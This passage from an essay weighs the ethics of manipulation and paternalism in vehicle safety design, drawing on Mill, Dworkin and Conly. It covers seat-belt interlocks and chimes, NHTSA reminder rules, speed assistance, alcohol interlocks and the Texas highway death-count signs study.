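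Cohen rejects even the presumption against manipulation. He counts a great deal of ordinary tact as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes more easily, and he thinks manipulation looks bad only because people picture extreme examples. On his view, the gentle voice in the calming cabin may need no more excuse than a tactful passenger does. Baron's account is more useful to safety designers. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, of trying to influence people too much or in the wrong ways. The opposite vice is failing to step in when one should, for example by letting a guest drive home drunk. A carmaker that refused on principle to influence its drivers could have this second vice.

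### Why it is wrong

Harm makes manipulation worse, but something else must also make it wrong. If harm to the target were the only reason, manipulating someone through a safety device could never wrong them as long as the device protected them. Noggle knows of few, if any, defences of the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target.

Many people think manipulation is wrong because it takes away autonomy, a person's control over her own decisions. Noggle complicates this view with another version of the Tonya example, in which she has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative trick to keep her away. He is supporting a decision she made for herself, yet it would have been better to help her without the trick. A defender of the autonomy account can say that the trick undermines Tonya's autonomy for an evening but protects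 it in the long run, so it is a small wrong that serves a larger good. Many unbelted drivers resemble Tonya, because they decided long ago to wear a seat belt but don't feel like it on a particular trip.

Sarah Buss argues that autonomy explains much less about what is wrong with manipulation than people suppose. Manipulators do not take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually depend on it. She adds that an autonomous person would not want to avoid all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it and people value being courted. One reply is that the ability to choose is not enough, because false information makes a person less able to reach her own goals even if she reasons perfectly. This reply works well against the inflated warning, because a user who needed the site and turned back for a false reason has lost something he wanted. It is weaker against the belt chime,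 which leaves the driver as well informed as before.

A third account starts from Kant's demand to treat people as more than mere means. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators are interested in reasons as "causal levers", and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one. Renzo objects that manipulators use people's capacity to act on reasons for their own ends, and he extends the objection to benevolent cases. If I manipulate you into reaching your own goal, I have made your happiness my end, but I have not treated you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This account explains better than the others why a driver might resent a device that has only ever done him good. But a strict Kantian, who respects people only as reasoners, might have to object to any appeal to feeling, and so count even the stick shaker as disrespectful to the pilot, which is absurd.

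Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when, and only because, it infringes some other right. Her view is useful even to people who reject it, because critics who apply it have to say which right is infringed. This is easy for the inflated warning, since users can reasonably expect not to hear lies from a product they rely on. It is harder to say what right a soft light infringes, unless the complaint is really about the camera that films the driver's face.

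### Mill's bridge

The classic case against protecting people from themselves is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Its harm principle allows society to force a competent adult to do something, or to stop him doing it, only to protect other people. His own health, happiness or virtue does not justify force. Mill was writing about legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion. He thought anyone may reason or plead with a reckless person, but not make him suffer for refusing.

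By Mill's standard, a chime that sounds for ten seconds is an entreaty, but one that continues until the driver gives in is a mild penalty for refusing. Mill was strict even about small penalties. He thought a tax meant solely to make alcohol harder to get differed from a ban only in degree. But he accepted laws requiring warning labels on poison, because no buyer could wish not to know that it was poisonous.

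Mill argued that if an official sees a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty. Liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. People who cite this example in favour of safety devices tend to omit that Mill limited it to cases where the harm is certain. Where there is only a danger, he thought others may warn the man but must let him judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. He made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents full reflection. Driving without a seat belt is dangerous, but the driver will almost certainly be fine on any given trip, so the bridge example justifies only a reminder.

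### Soft and hard paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2002, revised 2017) defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because the one interfering believes it will be good for them. Soft paternalists allow such interference only to find out whether the person knows what they are doing and is doing it voluntarily. If a man knows that a bridge is broken and wants to cross it anyway, soft paternalists must let him, while hard paternalists may sometimes still hold him back.

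Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism by the kind of mistake they correct. Weak paternalists correct mistakes about means. They would make a driver wear a seat belt if she prefers safety to convenience but fails to act on that preference. Strong paternalists also correct mistaken ends, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she really does care more about the wind in her hair than about safety.

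In an earlier paper, also called *Paternalism*, Dworkin found two arguments in Mill. The first is that interference does more harm than good, which can support a presumption against paternalism but never an absolute ban. The second rests on the value of free choice itself, but it still allows some paternalism, since a person can use one free choice to destroy his later ones. Mill's example was selling oneself into slavery, which is certain to end a person's freedom. A trip without a seat belt can also end all later choices, if the driver dies, but it hardly ever does.

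Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". This commits them to weak paternalism about ends, with means so mild that Dworkin doubts the word "paternalism" fits. A warning label does not interfere with anyone's liberty, and he suggests that "benevolence" could replace "paternalism" without losing anything important.

The test is easy to apply to a driver who has forgotten his belt, since he would thank whoever reminded him. With a driver who hates belts, it is unclear which of his judgements counts. In the car he thinks the belt is not worth the bother, and in hospital after a crash he would think it was. But most people regret a risk that turns out badly, so his regret does not settle the question. *A Political Justification of Nudging* makes this a general objection, arguing that policymakers often cannot identify people's true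 preferences and so should either admit to genuine paternalism or justify nudges by the costs that bad decisions impose on others. Mark White makes a similar point in *The Manipulation of Choice* (2013). He argues that a person's interests are too varied and personal for an official to know, so an official who claims to serve them is substituting his own idea of them.

White's objection applies more strongly to pensions and diets than to safety. Almost everyone wants to get home alive, so a designer who assumes this is not imposing an unusual value. But the designer cannot know how much noise and delay a particular driver would accept for a slightly better chance of getting home. In *The Ethics of Nudging*, Sunstein defends nudges partly because some of them save people's limited time and attention for things that matter more to them. Automatic headlights do this, but a chime takes up the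 driver's attention.

### Worse than a law, or not enough of one

Hausman and Welch accept some paternalism, including seat belt laws, but they do not treat nudges as a milder form of it. In a 2010 essay, quoted at length in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), they imagine a government that flashes the subliminal message "Brush your teeth!" during television programmes. If this worked, they argue, it might threaten liberty more than fining unbelted drivers does. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine still makes a choice, though from fewer options, whereas the viewer loses some control over how he evaluates and decides. The method is also easy to abuse.

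If Hausman and Welch are right, the calming cabin could be a worse intrusion than a law against aggressive driving, even though nobody pays a fine. But the comparison is persuasive largely because it assumes the message is highly effective. A faint light that slightly improves one driver in twenty interferes much less with anyone's deliberation, and a fine might well be the greater imposition. Hausman and Welch are more lenient about nudges that counteract a weakness without pushing towards any one option, such as a cooling-off period before a purchase becomes final. An email program that holds every outgoing message for ten seconds is similar. They also distinguish nudges that distort a decision further from those that replace one arbitrary influence with another, although they insist that deliberate shaping still imposes one person's will on someone else.

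Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, also dislikes nudging, but she wants more coercion instead. Nudges manipulate people, so they fail to respect them as reasoners, and they still leave people free to ruin themselves. She calls this "the worst of both worlds" and would rather ban cigarettes outright. She starts with a man who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. If he would not listen, she would grab his arm, and Mill would not object, because the man does not want antifreeze. Conly claims that ordinary life is full of such mistakes. In *The nanny state* (Star Tribune, 2013), she cites the optimism bias, people's tendency to think that a misfortune is less likely to happen to them than to others in the same position. Motorcyclists without helmets have heard the figures, but she thinks they only "sort of know" what a head injury would mean.

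Conly concludes that there is no natural line between informed and uninformed choices, or between discouraging an act and preventing it, and that the only remaining test is whether an intervention does more good than harm, including its psychological burden. But the lack of a sharp line doesn't show that this is the only test left. A motorcyclist who has read the accident statistics is making a far more informed choice than a man who mistakes antifreeze for lemonade, however we classify the cases between them. Her test also requires putting a value on the pleasure of riding without a helmet, and the rider and the legislator disagree about that value. Conly admits that for some people a 32-ounce soda is the right choice and that a ban would deprive them of something, though not much.

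Even if Conly is right, her argument does little to justify a company covertly steering its users. She defends open laws that an elected government passes and voters can repeal, but the public has no vote on design choices such as the colour of a cabin light.

### Four drivers

The first driver is sober, alone on an empty road, and not wearing his belt. Mill would warn him and then leave him be. A soft paternalist would do the same once sure he knew the risk, and a chime that stops after ten seconds does about that much. A permanent chime needs a stronger argument. If he prefers safety and is only being lazy, a weak paternalist can defend the noise. Dworkin describes another argument, that people thinking calmly would agree to compulsory belts because they know they undervalue future benefits. A third argument is that a crash would also affect the ambulance crew and his family. Mill at first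 excluded costs like these by counting only what a person's conduct does to others "directly, and in the first instance", although he promised to return to them. The lone driver is the hardest of the four cases for anyone who defends influence by its safety purpose, and the one carmakers deal with most often, since many people drive alone.

The second driver is doing 70 km/h past a school. Protecting the children is not paternalism, and the harm principle permits compulsion here. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, include speeding among the decisions in which drivers exercise autonomy, but they say that autonomy must coexist with safety and other values. The driver's preferences cannot make up for the fact that the children never agreed to the risk.

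A risk to others does more to justify open force by a carmaker than trickery, such as a false message that police are waiting round the corner, although trickery may look gentler. Some Kantians would forbid the lie even here, as Dworkin notes, because they rule out lying even to stop one person harming another. But one can object to the lie without accepting an absolute ban. If lying is a pro tanto wrong, the carmaker may lie only when nothing less objectionable would work, and a loud alarm, a stiffer pedal or a speed limiter nearly always would.

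The third driver is falling asleep on a motorway at two in the morning. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) reports Joel Feinberg's view that the state may stop people harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Nobody chooses to fall asleep at the wheel, so Feinberg's view would allow a car to shake the driver's seat even if he were endangering no one else. He cannot follow an argument in that state, and the shaking wakes him so that he can reason again, rather than replacing his reasoning with the carmaker's.

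A driver's drowsiness permits a carmaker to protect the decision he would make if he were fully awake, which is presumably to stop and rest. It does not permit the carmaker to send him to a hotel that pays commission. The permission ends once he has slept, and it depends on his really being drowsy. An alert driver whom the camera misjudges because his eyes are half closed is like a man stopped from crossing a sound bridge, and he needs a quick way to overrule the car. Not all altered states justify influence equally. Mill's phrase about "excitement" could cover the angry driver in the calming cabin, but most angry people can still make decisions, and if ordinary irritation counted as impairment, almost every driver in rush-hour traffic would be impaired.

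The fourth driver knows that she drives badly when she is tired, so one afternoon she tells her car not to start between midnight and five, whatever she says at the time. By Dworkin's definition this is not paternalism, because she has consented. He thinks any sensible view must distinguish doing people good at their request from forcing it on them. Her request could even cover methods that would otherwise be manipulative. If she had asked the car to show a clock that runs ten minutes fast, she would have agreed to the trick, much as footballers agree to feints, and the presumption against it might no longer apply.

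At one o'clock on Tuesday morning, she wants to drive and the car will not start. She is competent and objects, but she was also competent when she gave the instruction. Mill's discussion of slavery contracts helps a little. He thought a person cannot use her freedom to give up her freedom for good, and that people who bind themselves to each other in matters that concern only them should be able to release one another. So she must be able to cancel the instruction, but not necessarily at once, in the state she was guarding against. Allowing cancellations only in daylight would respect both of her decisions.

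Her consent covers only what she had in mind on Sunday, which was coming home tired from parties, not driving a feverish child to hospital. It does not bind her brother when he borrows the car. It also has to be a real request. A clause on page forty of the purchase contract, or a box that the dealer ticked for her, is not evidence of what she wanted. If the car refuses to start on the basis of either, she is in the same position as the first driver, except that her car is harder to overrule.

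### Does safety always win?

A safety purpose does not by itself justify influence that would otherwise be wrong, even though a life matters more than a little annoyance or a white lie. Dworkin argues that only a view that ignores the means could treat a good aim as sufficient justification. Even Conly, who cares less about autonomy than almost anyone in this debate, thinks that a law that is too painful is a bad law. Nobody puts safety first in every case. If we did, no car would go faster than 20 km/h. Conly points out that when governments set construction standards for cars, they consider what people can afford as well as what would protect them.

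The more reasonable version of the argument is that a safety benefit can outweigh a small wrong. Whether it does depends on the alternatives and the numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest warning page turns back 88 users in 100, an inflated one turns back 90, and one in 1,000 visitors to the suspect sites loses a password. Among 100,000 users, the inflated page turns back 2,000 more. Two of them would have lost a password, and the other 1,998 give up a site that would have done them no harm. Everyone who sees the page reads something false. Preventing two stolen passwords does not seem enough to justify that. If the page were protecting people from a fatal dose instead, saving two lives would be a serious argument for it, though the team would still have to show that no better honest page was available.

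Small probabilities can also mislead in the other direction. Assume that wearing a belt prevents one death in every 20 million trips. On a single drive to the corner shop the benefit is negligible, and a driver who ignores it is not being irrational. But someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years makes about 40,000, and over that time the belt has a 1 in 500 chance of saving his life. If being saved would give him another 40 years, the belt adds about 29 days to his life on average. Buckling up takes perhaps four seconds, or 44 hours in all. Most people would accept this trade if they considered all the trips together, but they never do, because they decide one trip at a time. This is probably the best argument for the chime in the case of the first driver, and it doesn't require claiming that he is irrational.

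An engineer who assesses a chime, a vibrating seat, a nagging voice and a lane alert one by one may find each worth having, but together they can subject the driver to correction for the whole trip, a result nobody chose. *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges* (Shang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a review of 23 papers, lists proportionality, transparency and a meaningful way to opt out among the conditions for a legitimate nudge. A proportionality test would catch this problem only if it covered all the car's alerts together. Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism under seven conditions, counts the developmental value of choice among the strongest objections to it. People learn to judge risks by judging them, and a driver whose car corrects every small lapse gets less practice.

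People still disagree about acceptable risk when they all have the same figures. Dworkin cites experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum in which people's views on whether a nudge was manipulative depended on whether it favored their own politics. Safety engineers may have a similar bias and find an influence harmless because they share its aim. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that technology which bypasses individual decisions can leave personal choices to designers and manufacturers who have neither the right nor any particular competence to make them. An engineer knows the odds of a crash much better than the driver does, but has no special knowledge of how much the driver minds the noise.

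When only the user is in danger, this is a reason to let her adjust the device or turn it off. When others, such as pedestrians, are at risk, neither she nor the manufacturer should have the last word, because neither represents them. A speed limit is a public, if imperfect, decision about how much risk is acceptable. A car that sounds an alarm at the limit applies a decision the driver can look up and vote against, but one that sounds it 10 km/h below the limit applies the manufacturer's own view of acceptable risk.

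## When is an open block fairer than a nudge?

Hausman and Welch's objection to hidden influence was about control over one's own thinking. There is also a political reason to prefer an open rule, because people can only object to an influence they know about. Drivers can look up a speed limit, vote against it and challenge a fine in court, but they can't do the same with a cabin light that calms them without their knowledge, even though the light forbids nothing.

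A driver whose car will not start knows that something is stopping him and can usually find out what it is and who put it there. He can then complain, buy another make or write to his representative. A company that steers him quietly avoids these responses, and may do it quietly for that reason.

A nudge has the advantage of leaving the choice open. A driver taking a bleeding passenger to hospital can ignore a warning light but not an interlock. Putting the block to a vote doesn't help the drivers who lose, since they have to put up with it on every trip. Laws fall somewhere between blocks and nudges. According to Kidd's *Seat belts*, belt laws increase belt use, especially when police publicise their enforcement. A driver can still break the law, though, and explain himself to an officer or a judge.

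According to Kiener (2021), people usually judge public policy nudges by whether they are transparent, rational and easy to resist. An interlock is transparent but very hard to resist. The calming cabin isn't transparent, and although it is easy to resist in theory, a driver probably can't easily resist something he hasn't noticed.

In *The voluntariness of persuasive technology*, Smids treats voluntariness as the most important ethical question about such technology. Coercive technologies control people by force or credible threat, and manipulative ones by influencing them in ways they are unaware of and cannot control. Neither produces voluntary change, so neither meets the standard definition of persuasive technology. To assess a device, Smids asks whether an outside influence controls the user and whether the user acts intentionally.

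A driver who buckles up because a chime reminded him does so intentionally, and a few seconds of noise hardly control him. If an interlock keeps the car from moving until he buckles up, he still acts intentionally, but the interlock controls what he does. A driver calmed by a light he never noticed did not intend to calm down at all. If a voluntary response must be both intentional and largely free of control, the interlock and the hidden light both fail the test, so voluntariness alone cannot settle which is fairer. They still differ in what people can do about them afterwards, and American drivers actively opposed the interlock in the 1970s.

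### The seat belt interlock

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required the interlock in 1974 models from 15 August 1973. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the car would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches. Drivers had been defeating earlier reminders by fastening the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it, and supporters expected the interlock to prevent both.

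The interlock did increase belt use. Marist Poll, an American survey institute, notes that only 11% to 14% of Americans wore belts at the time, and that people used them more in cars with interlocks than in cars with reminders or nothing. In March 1974 NHTSA estimated that proper belt use in the new models was 60% at most, and expected it to fall as drivers learned to disable the device. Even half that rate would have been more than double the national one.

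But many drivers felt controlled. Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) reported that the House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly for a bill by Louis Wyman of New Hampshire to ban the interlock. The ban became law on 27 October. Until 2012, the U.S. Code (2009) also barred NHTSA from requiring any belt buzzer that sounded outside the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key.

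Supporters of open blocks can say that this is how things should work. People saw the device, objected, and got rid of it within 15 months, which they could not have done with a hidden light. But Congress also stopped NHTSA from requiring long buzzers, even though these would have left drivers free to go unbelted. The timing was also poor, because only about one person in eight wore a belt, so the interlock forced a new habit on nearly everyone at once.

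A 2012 highway law lifted the eight-second limit and allowed NHTSA to accept an interlock as one way of meeting a safety standard, according to *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Under the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts*, a standard still may not require an interlock that prevents people from starting or operating a car unbelted.

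### What persistent reminders achieve

Carmakers adopted long seat-belt chimes without waiting for a new standard. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) reports that about 93% of 2022 models had a front-seat chime lasting at least a minute and a half. Carmakers have also strengthened their reminders in response to IIHS safety ratings. The long chime, which Congress had kept the government from requiring, therefore reached most American drivers without a vote.

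In *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock*, Kidd and Singer (2019) tested whether a block works better than a long chime. They recruited 49 people who did not always wear a seat belt and had recently received a ticket for not wearing one. Each person drove two cars for a week each. They added data from 32 similar drivers in an earlier trial and compared each device with a weak Chevrolet reminder that chimed three times for seven seconds.

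| Device | What happens to an unbelted driver | Belt use compared with the weak reminder |
|---|---|---|
| BMW reminder | A chime sounds for 90 to 100 seconds | 30% higher |
| Subaru reminder | A chime sounds until he buckles up | 34% higher |
| Speed-limiting interlock | The car stays below 15 mph (24 km/h) | 33% higher |
| Gearshift interlock | He cannot shift into gear | 16% higher, not statistically significant |

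These increases are relative, so someone who used to buckle up on 60 trips in 100 would do so on about 80 after a 34% increase. The groups were small, and the true effect of the endless chime could be anywhere from 13% to 60%, so the study cannot show which of the three stronger devices is best. But it suggests that a long chime can work about as well as a block.

The estimated 16% gain from the gearshift interlock is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it comes from a decline in the reminder group. Automotive Fleet reported that in the earlier trial, belt use rose from 85% to 89% between the first and second weeks in the interlock group and fell from 77% to 69% in the reminder group. Drivers may have been getting used to the weak reminder, but two weeks is too short to tell.

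David Kidd, who led the study, had expected the interlocks to work better. He explained that many people forget their belts and need only a persistent reminder, while people who dislike belts find a way round an interlock. More participants got round the speed-limiting interlock than the chimes. The interlock's mistakes were also worse than those of a chime, which the driver only has to listen to. Two drivers told IIHS that the car had slowed suddenly because it mistook groceries or other objects for an unbelted passenger, and two said that a sudden slowdown had nearly caused a crash.

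Participants in the main study found interlocks less acceptable than reminders, but people in a companion study, who tried each device on a short drive, found interlocks no less acceptable. This may be because people discover an interlock's faults only through longer use. Anyone polling the public about a proposed block should probably ask people who have driven with one for a while.

### The American rule on reminders

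NHTSA's 2025 rule requires a warning light for as long as the car is on and someone in a front outboard seat is unbelted. A chime must sound for at least 30 seconds when the driver switches the car on, and then continuously or at intervals whenever the car is moving at 10 km/h or more, until the person buckles up. For rear seats, the rule requires a 60-second light at the start of the trip, and a 30-second light and chime if someone unbuckles during the trip.

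NHTSA first proposed an endless front-seat chime that began as soon as the car was on. Carmakers objected that it would sound while people sat in a parked car listening to music or waiting for an electric car to charge. The speed threshold addresses that complaint and also spares people rolling down a long driveway to their mailbox. NHTSA had to take such complaints seriously because the law requires it to consider whether the public will accept a standard. In 1979, a federal appeals court told the agency that it could not count on a safety system to work "without public cooperation".

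NHTSA expects the whole rule to save about 50 lives and prevent more than 500 injuries a year. The front-seat changes account for only 22 of those lives, while IIHS estimated that persistent reminders could save up to 1,489. Much of the gap arises because IIHS assumed belt use would rise by 34% in every car on the road, whereas NHTSA counted only the improvement on new cars, nearly all of which already have long chimes. NHTSA also cautiously assumed that people who never wear a belt would continue not to.

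Carmakers were to comply with the rule for front seats by September 2026 and for rear seats a year later, but they petitioned for more time to redesign instrument panels and test software. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026), an interim rule issued in April, moved both dates to 1 September 2028. Until then, carmakers need only meet the 1974 minimum, a four-to-eight-second chime for the driver alone.

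This rule is far more open to challenge than any design decision inside a company, because NHTSA published a draft, answered the objections and changed its mind on some points. But most of the objections to the endless chime came from carmakers and their trade associations, and few from the people who will have to listen to it. A Mr Gaal suggested a two-minute pause before the endless chime starts for someone who unbuckles on the road, but the final rule does not include one.

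### Intelligent Speed Assistance

Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) detects the speed limit from road signs or a digital map and reacts when the driver exceeds it. The European Union has required it in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Carmakers may use a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or control of the car's speed. In every version the driver can still exceed the limit, if necessary by pressing harder on the pedal. She can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car.

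Even the strictest version of ISA is a default rather than a block, because a driver can reject it as often as she likes, though never permanently. Someone who makes two trips a day and dislikes the system has to switch it off about 700 times a year. Switching it off once takes little effort, which is why it looks like a nudge, but over a year the effort becomes a noticeable burden. That burden is easier to justify here than with a seat belt, because speeding endangers other people and the speed limit is a public decision.

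*User acceptance of speed assistance systems* (Ekholm and Garp, 2020), a master's thesis done with the Swedish safety supplier Autoliv, reports in its literature review that more intrusive intelligent speed assistance (ISA) reduces speeding more. It also notes concern that warning and intervening systems frustrate drivers. After developing and testing designs with Swedish drivers, Ekholm and Garp concluded that the strength of the response should match how serious the driver thinks the violation is, and that drivers need to feel in control. The research was qualitative, so it shows what drivers object to but not how many would switch a system off.

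Those guidelines are good advice for getting drivers to leave the system on, but they would let the driver decide how much speeding matters. According to the thesis, 35% of Swedish drivers exceed the limit in towns. Many of them presumably think that a few kilometres per hour over is harmless, but pedestrians may disagree. A car that responds only as strongly as its driver thinks right will respond most weakly to the drivers who take speeding least seriously.

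Autoliv responded to the complaint that ISA is too aggressive by looking for nudges, such as lights on the steering wheel or signals through the seat belt. One of the four designs in the thesis used visual illusions. This points to a risk in treating acceptance as the goal, because a designer can reduce complaints by making an influence harder to notice. Drivers who leave a warning sound on have at least heard it and decided to put up with it, but drivers who don't complain about an illusion may not know it is there.

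### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock prevents a car from starting until the driver blows into a tube and the device detects little or no alcohol. It also requires further tests at random times during the drive, so that a sober friend cannot take the first test and then leave. In the United States, courts and licensing authorities impose these devices mainly on people convicted of drunk driving.

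*In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts* (Walford, 2026) summarises a report by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD). The devices blocked more than 336,000 attempts in 2025 by drivers at or over the usual American limit of 0.08. MADD also says they reduce repeat offences by 67%, and that drunk-driving deaths fall by 26% in states that require them for all offenders. The number of blocked starts overstates the benefit, since some of these drivers would have got home safely and others may have tried again later or borrowed another car. States that require the devices for all offenders may also police drunk driving harder, which would explain part of the 26% fall.

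Even so, this block is easier to defend than the belt interlock of 1974. It protects other road users, and it applies to people a court has found guilty, who could contest the charge. Under the laws MADD favours, a driver could have it removed after a sustained record of sober driving. It can also restrict him less than the traditional penalty, a suspended licence, because he can still drive to work when he is sober. For this reason, MADD wants states to let offenders start using an interlock immediately after arrest or conviction. Many states still let offenders wait out the suspension without ever installing the device, and some offenders prefer to do so.

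### When annoyance becomes pressure

Persistent chimes and ISA warnings leave the choice open, but they can still wear people down. NHTSA acknowledges that annoying features, such as a longer chime, tend to make a warning more effective. For the first few seconds a chime informs the driver, who may not have noticed that he is unbelted. By the second minute he knows, so the sound can only work by being unpleasant, and at roughly that point the reminder becomes pressure. A designer can check for this by asking whether the device would work as well if the sound were pleasant.

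This kind of pressure can be justified, as a small fine can, but there should be no more of it than the purpose needs. Kidd found in 2012 that a chime that continued indefinitely but sounded only a fifth of the time raised belt use as much as one that never paused. NHTSA accordingly set its minimum at 6 seconds of chiming in every 30. A carmaker that uses a continuous chime subjects the driver to five times as much noise for no known benefit.

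It also matters how many of the people being pressured would agree with the aim. About 5% of American car occupants never or seldom wear a seat belt. In NHTSA's survey, 63% of drivers who never or rarely wear one agreed that they would want to have one on in a crash. For most of them, the chime works against a habit they do not really defend. Mill would have warned the others and then left them alone, at least when they drive by themselves.

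Drivers determined not to wear a belt get around the reminder. In Kidd and Singer's study, seven of the 33 drivers with the two long chimes did so. NHTSA expects some of this and has decided for now not to make the systems harder to defeat. But a belt fastened behind the driver's back silences the reminder on every later trip, including trips when he would have wanted it. The international regulation that European carmakers follow allows drivers to deactivate the belt warning, which seems better than leaving them to find a workaround. An off switch that resets after a while, like the one for ISA, would let a determined driver refuse without losing the reminder permanently.

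Ford told NHTSA that farmers, ranchers and construction workers get in and out of their vehicles all day, and that a persistent seat belt chime often makes no sense for them. The chime's speed threshold helps them only if they drive very slowly. A farmer crossing his own field at 15 km/h, alone and with nothing to hit, hears the same chime as a driver on a motorway. A police officer who saw him unbelted would probably let him go.

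## Do safety nudges work, and can they cause harm?

The chime that sounds as the farmer crosses his field intrudes on him and makes almost nobody safer. Even if saving lives can outweigh a small wrong, that justification doesn't apply to a device that saves nobody, and a device that causes crashes is worse. Defending an influence by its safety purpose therefore requires predicting its effects on real roads or in real hospital wards, and the prediction may be wrong.

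Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, asks how much a weak effect counts against a nudge. One objection is that a government that pays for a nudge that barely works could have spent the money better. But a defender can reply that a weaker nudge is also less objectionable because it controls people less, and advocates such as Saghai want nudges to be easy to resist anyway.

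Dung answers that as nudges become less effective, their benefits shrink faster than most objections to them weaken. A hidden nudge is just as hidden when it fails, and a doctor who owes her patient the whole truth breaks that duty by slanting the framing, even if the patient would have agreed anyway. Objections about autonomy depend on whether the wrong lies in trying to bypass someone's judgement or in succeeding. A failed attempt is still wrong in the first case but does little harm in the second. Dung suspects that most people who raise this objection care about both the attempt and its success, and grants that the argument is not conclusive.

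By this reasoning, an exaggerated warning is still a lie even if it turns back no more people than an honest one, and the camera in the calming cabin films the driver whether or not the light calms him. Dung does allow that a nudge's failure is harmless when it fails only with people who would gain nothing from obeying it, so the farmer ignoring a chime does not make the chime worse.

### Death counts on Texas highways

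In August 2012 the Texas Department of Transportation began showing the number of road deaths so far that year on its electronic highway signs, in messages such as "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads". Officials hoped the number would make drivers more careful, and at least 27 states adopted the idea. The message is true, open and easy to ignore, so it would be manipulation under few philosophical accounts.

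*Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (Hall and Madsen, 2020; later version published in *Science*, 2022) measures the effect of these signs. Simply comparing times with and without the message would be misleading, because highway agencies tend to show death counts when they have nothing more urgent to display, and those times are safer. The study avoids this problem by using data from Texas, where engineers show the count only in the week before each monthly meeting of the state's Transportation Commission. The meeting dates have nothing to do with traffic.

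Hall and Madsen therefore compared each stretch of road with itself. For example, they compared crashes on one stretch between 2 and 3 pm on Thursday 18 July 2013, in a campaign week, with crashes in the same hour on the other three Thursdays of that month. They also adjusted for rain and public holidays. In case the week before a meeting had always been more dangerous, they subtracted any difference between the same weeks from January 2010 to July 2012, before the campaign began. The study covered 886 signs and ran to the end of 2017.

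In campaign weeks there were 1.36% more crashes over the 10 km after a sign. This understates the message's effect, because traffic alerts took priority and the death count was often not displayed. In campaign weeks, the share of time that a sign showed the count rose by about 30 percentage points. If the campaign affected crashes only through the message, showing it all the time would raise crashes by 1.36 ÷ 0.302, or about 4.5%. Hall and Madsen compare this to raising the speed limit by at least 3 mph (5 km/h). Some engineers switched the message on early, and when Hall and Madsen treated the preceding Sunday as part of the campaign, the estimate rose to 7.9%. University of Toronto's *Highway death toll signs associated with more crashes, researchers find* gives the 4.5% figure for the published version.

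Two checks support the result. Crashes did not rise on the stretches before a sign, where drivers had not yet seen it, and the weeks before meetings were no more dangerous near the signs until the campaign started. Statewide crashes were also 1.98% higher in campaign weeks, which suggests that safer driving elsewhere did not offset the harm. This third check is weaker evidence, because the increase arises almost entirely from the same weeks having been unusually safe before 2012.

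Hall and Madsen estimate that the messages cause 2,600 extra crashes and 16 deaths a year in Texas. Only 0.58% of crashes were fatal, too few to detect an effect, so they extrapolated the number of deaths by assuming that fatal crashes rose by the same percentage as other crashes.

### Why would a true warning cause crashes?

Hall and Madsen think that a shocking number takes up attention that drivers need for the road. If so, larger numbers should do more harm. The Texas signs allow a test of this because their count resets every February. In that month, the message was associated with 3.6% fewer crashes, although the evidence for this drop is weak. The effect on crashes then worsened over the year, and the message was harmful from October to January. When the count reset, the effect fell by 11 percentage points. Bad winter weather cannot easily explain such a sudden fall, because January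 and February are both winter months.

The harm was also greater on roads that are more demanding to drive, with more traffic, lanes and junctions. The message seems to have helped on the simplest roads. Multi-vehicle crashes rose by 1.61%, while single-vehicle crashes did not rise detectably. This is what one would expect if distracted drivers drift out of their lane but seldom leave the road. Alerts about missing children and elderly people had no detectable effect, so the harm probably does not come from reading alone.

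The summer months don't fit the pattern, because the effect was unusually small or large then. Hall and Madsen attribute the bad result in July to an influx of tourists who don't know the roads. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the data.

Ullman and Chrysler (2022), in *How safe are safety messages?*, a commentary from the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, accept that the death counts caused crashes but doubt that they did so by shocking drivers. Earlier research found that statistics in safety campaigns mostly fail to change drivers' attitudes, largely because of the same optimism bias that Conly cites, so a death count seems unlikely to shock drivers into crashing. Ullman and Chrysler suggest that the whole sign may be too much to take in. The Texas messages paired the count with a slogan and often left it unclear what the driver should do, so drivers may have kept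 trying to work them out well after passing the sign. On this view, a count of speeding tickets would do as much harm as a count of deaths.

This idea explains the crashes on busy roads but not the change after the February reset, since the sign is about as long and as vague in February as in January. Ullman and Chrysler recommend checking the types of crash to find the cause. Distracted drivers brake late, so distraction should cause more rear-end collisions. Designers need to know the cause because a shorter sign would reduce distraction but might be just as alarming.

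### Later tests on other roads

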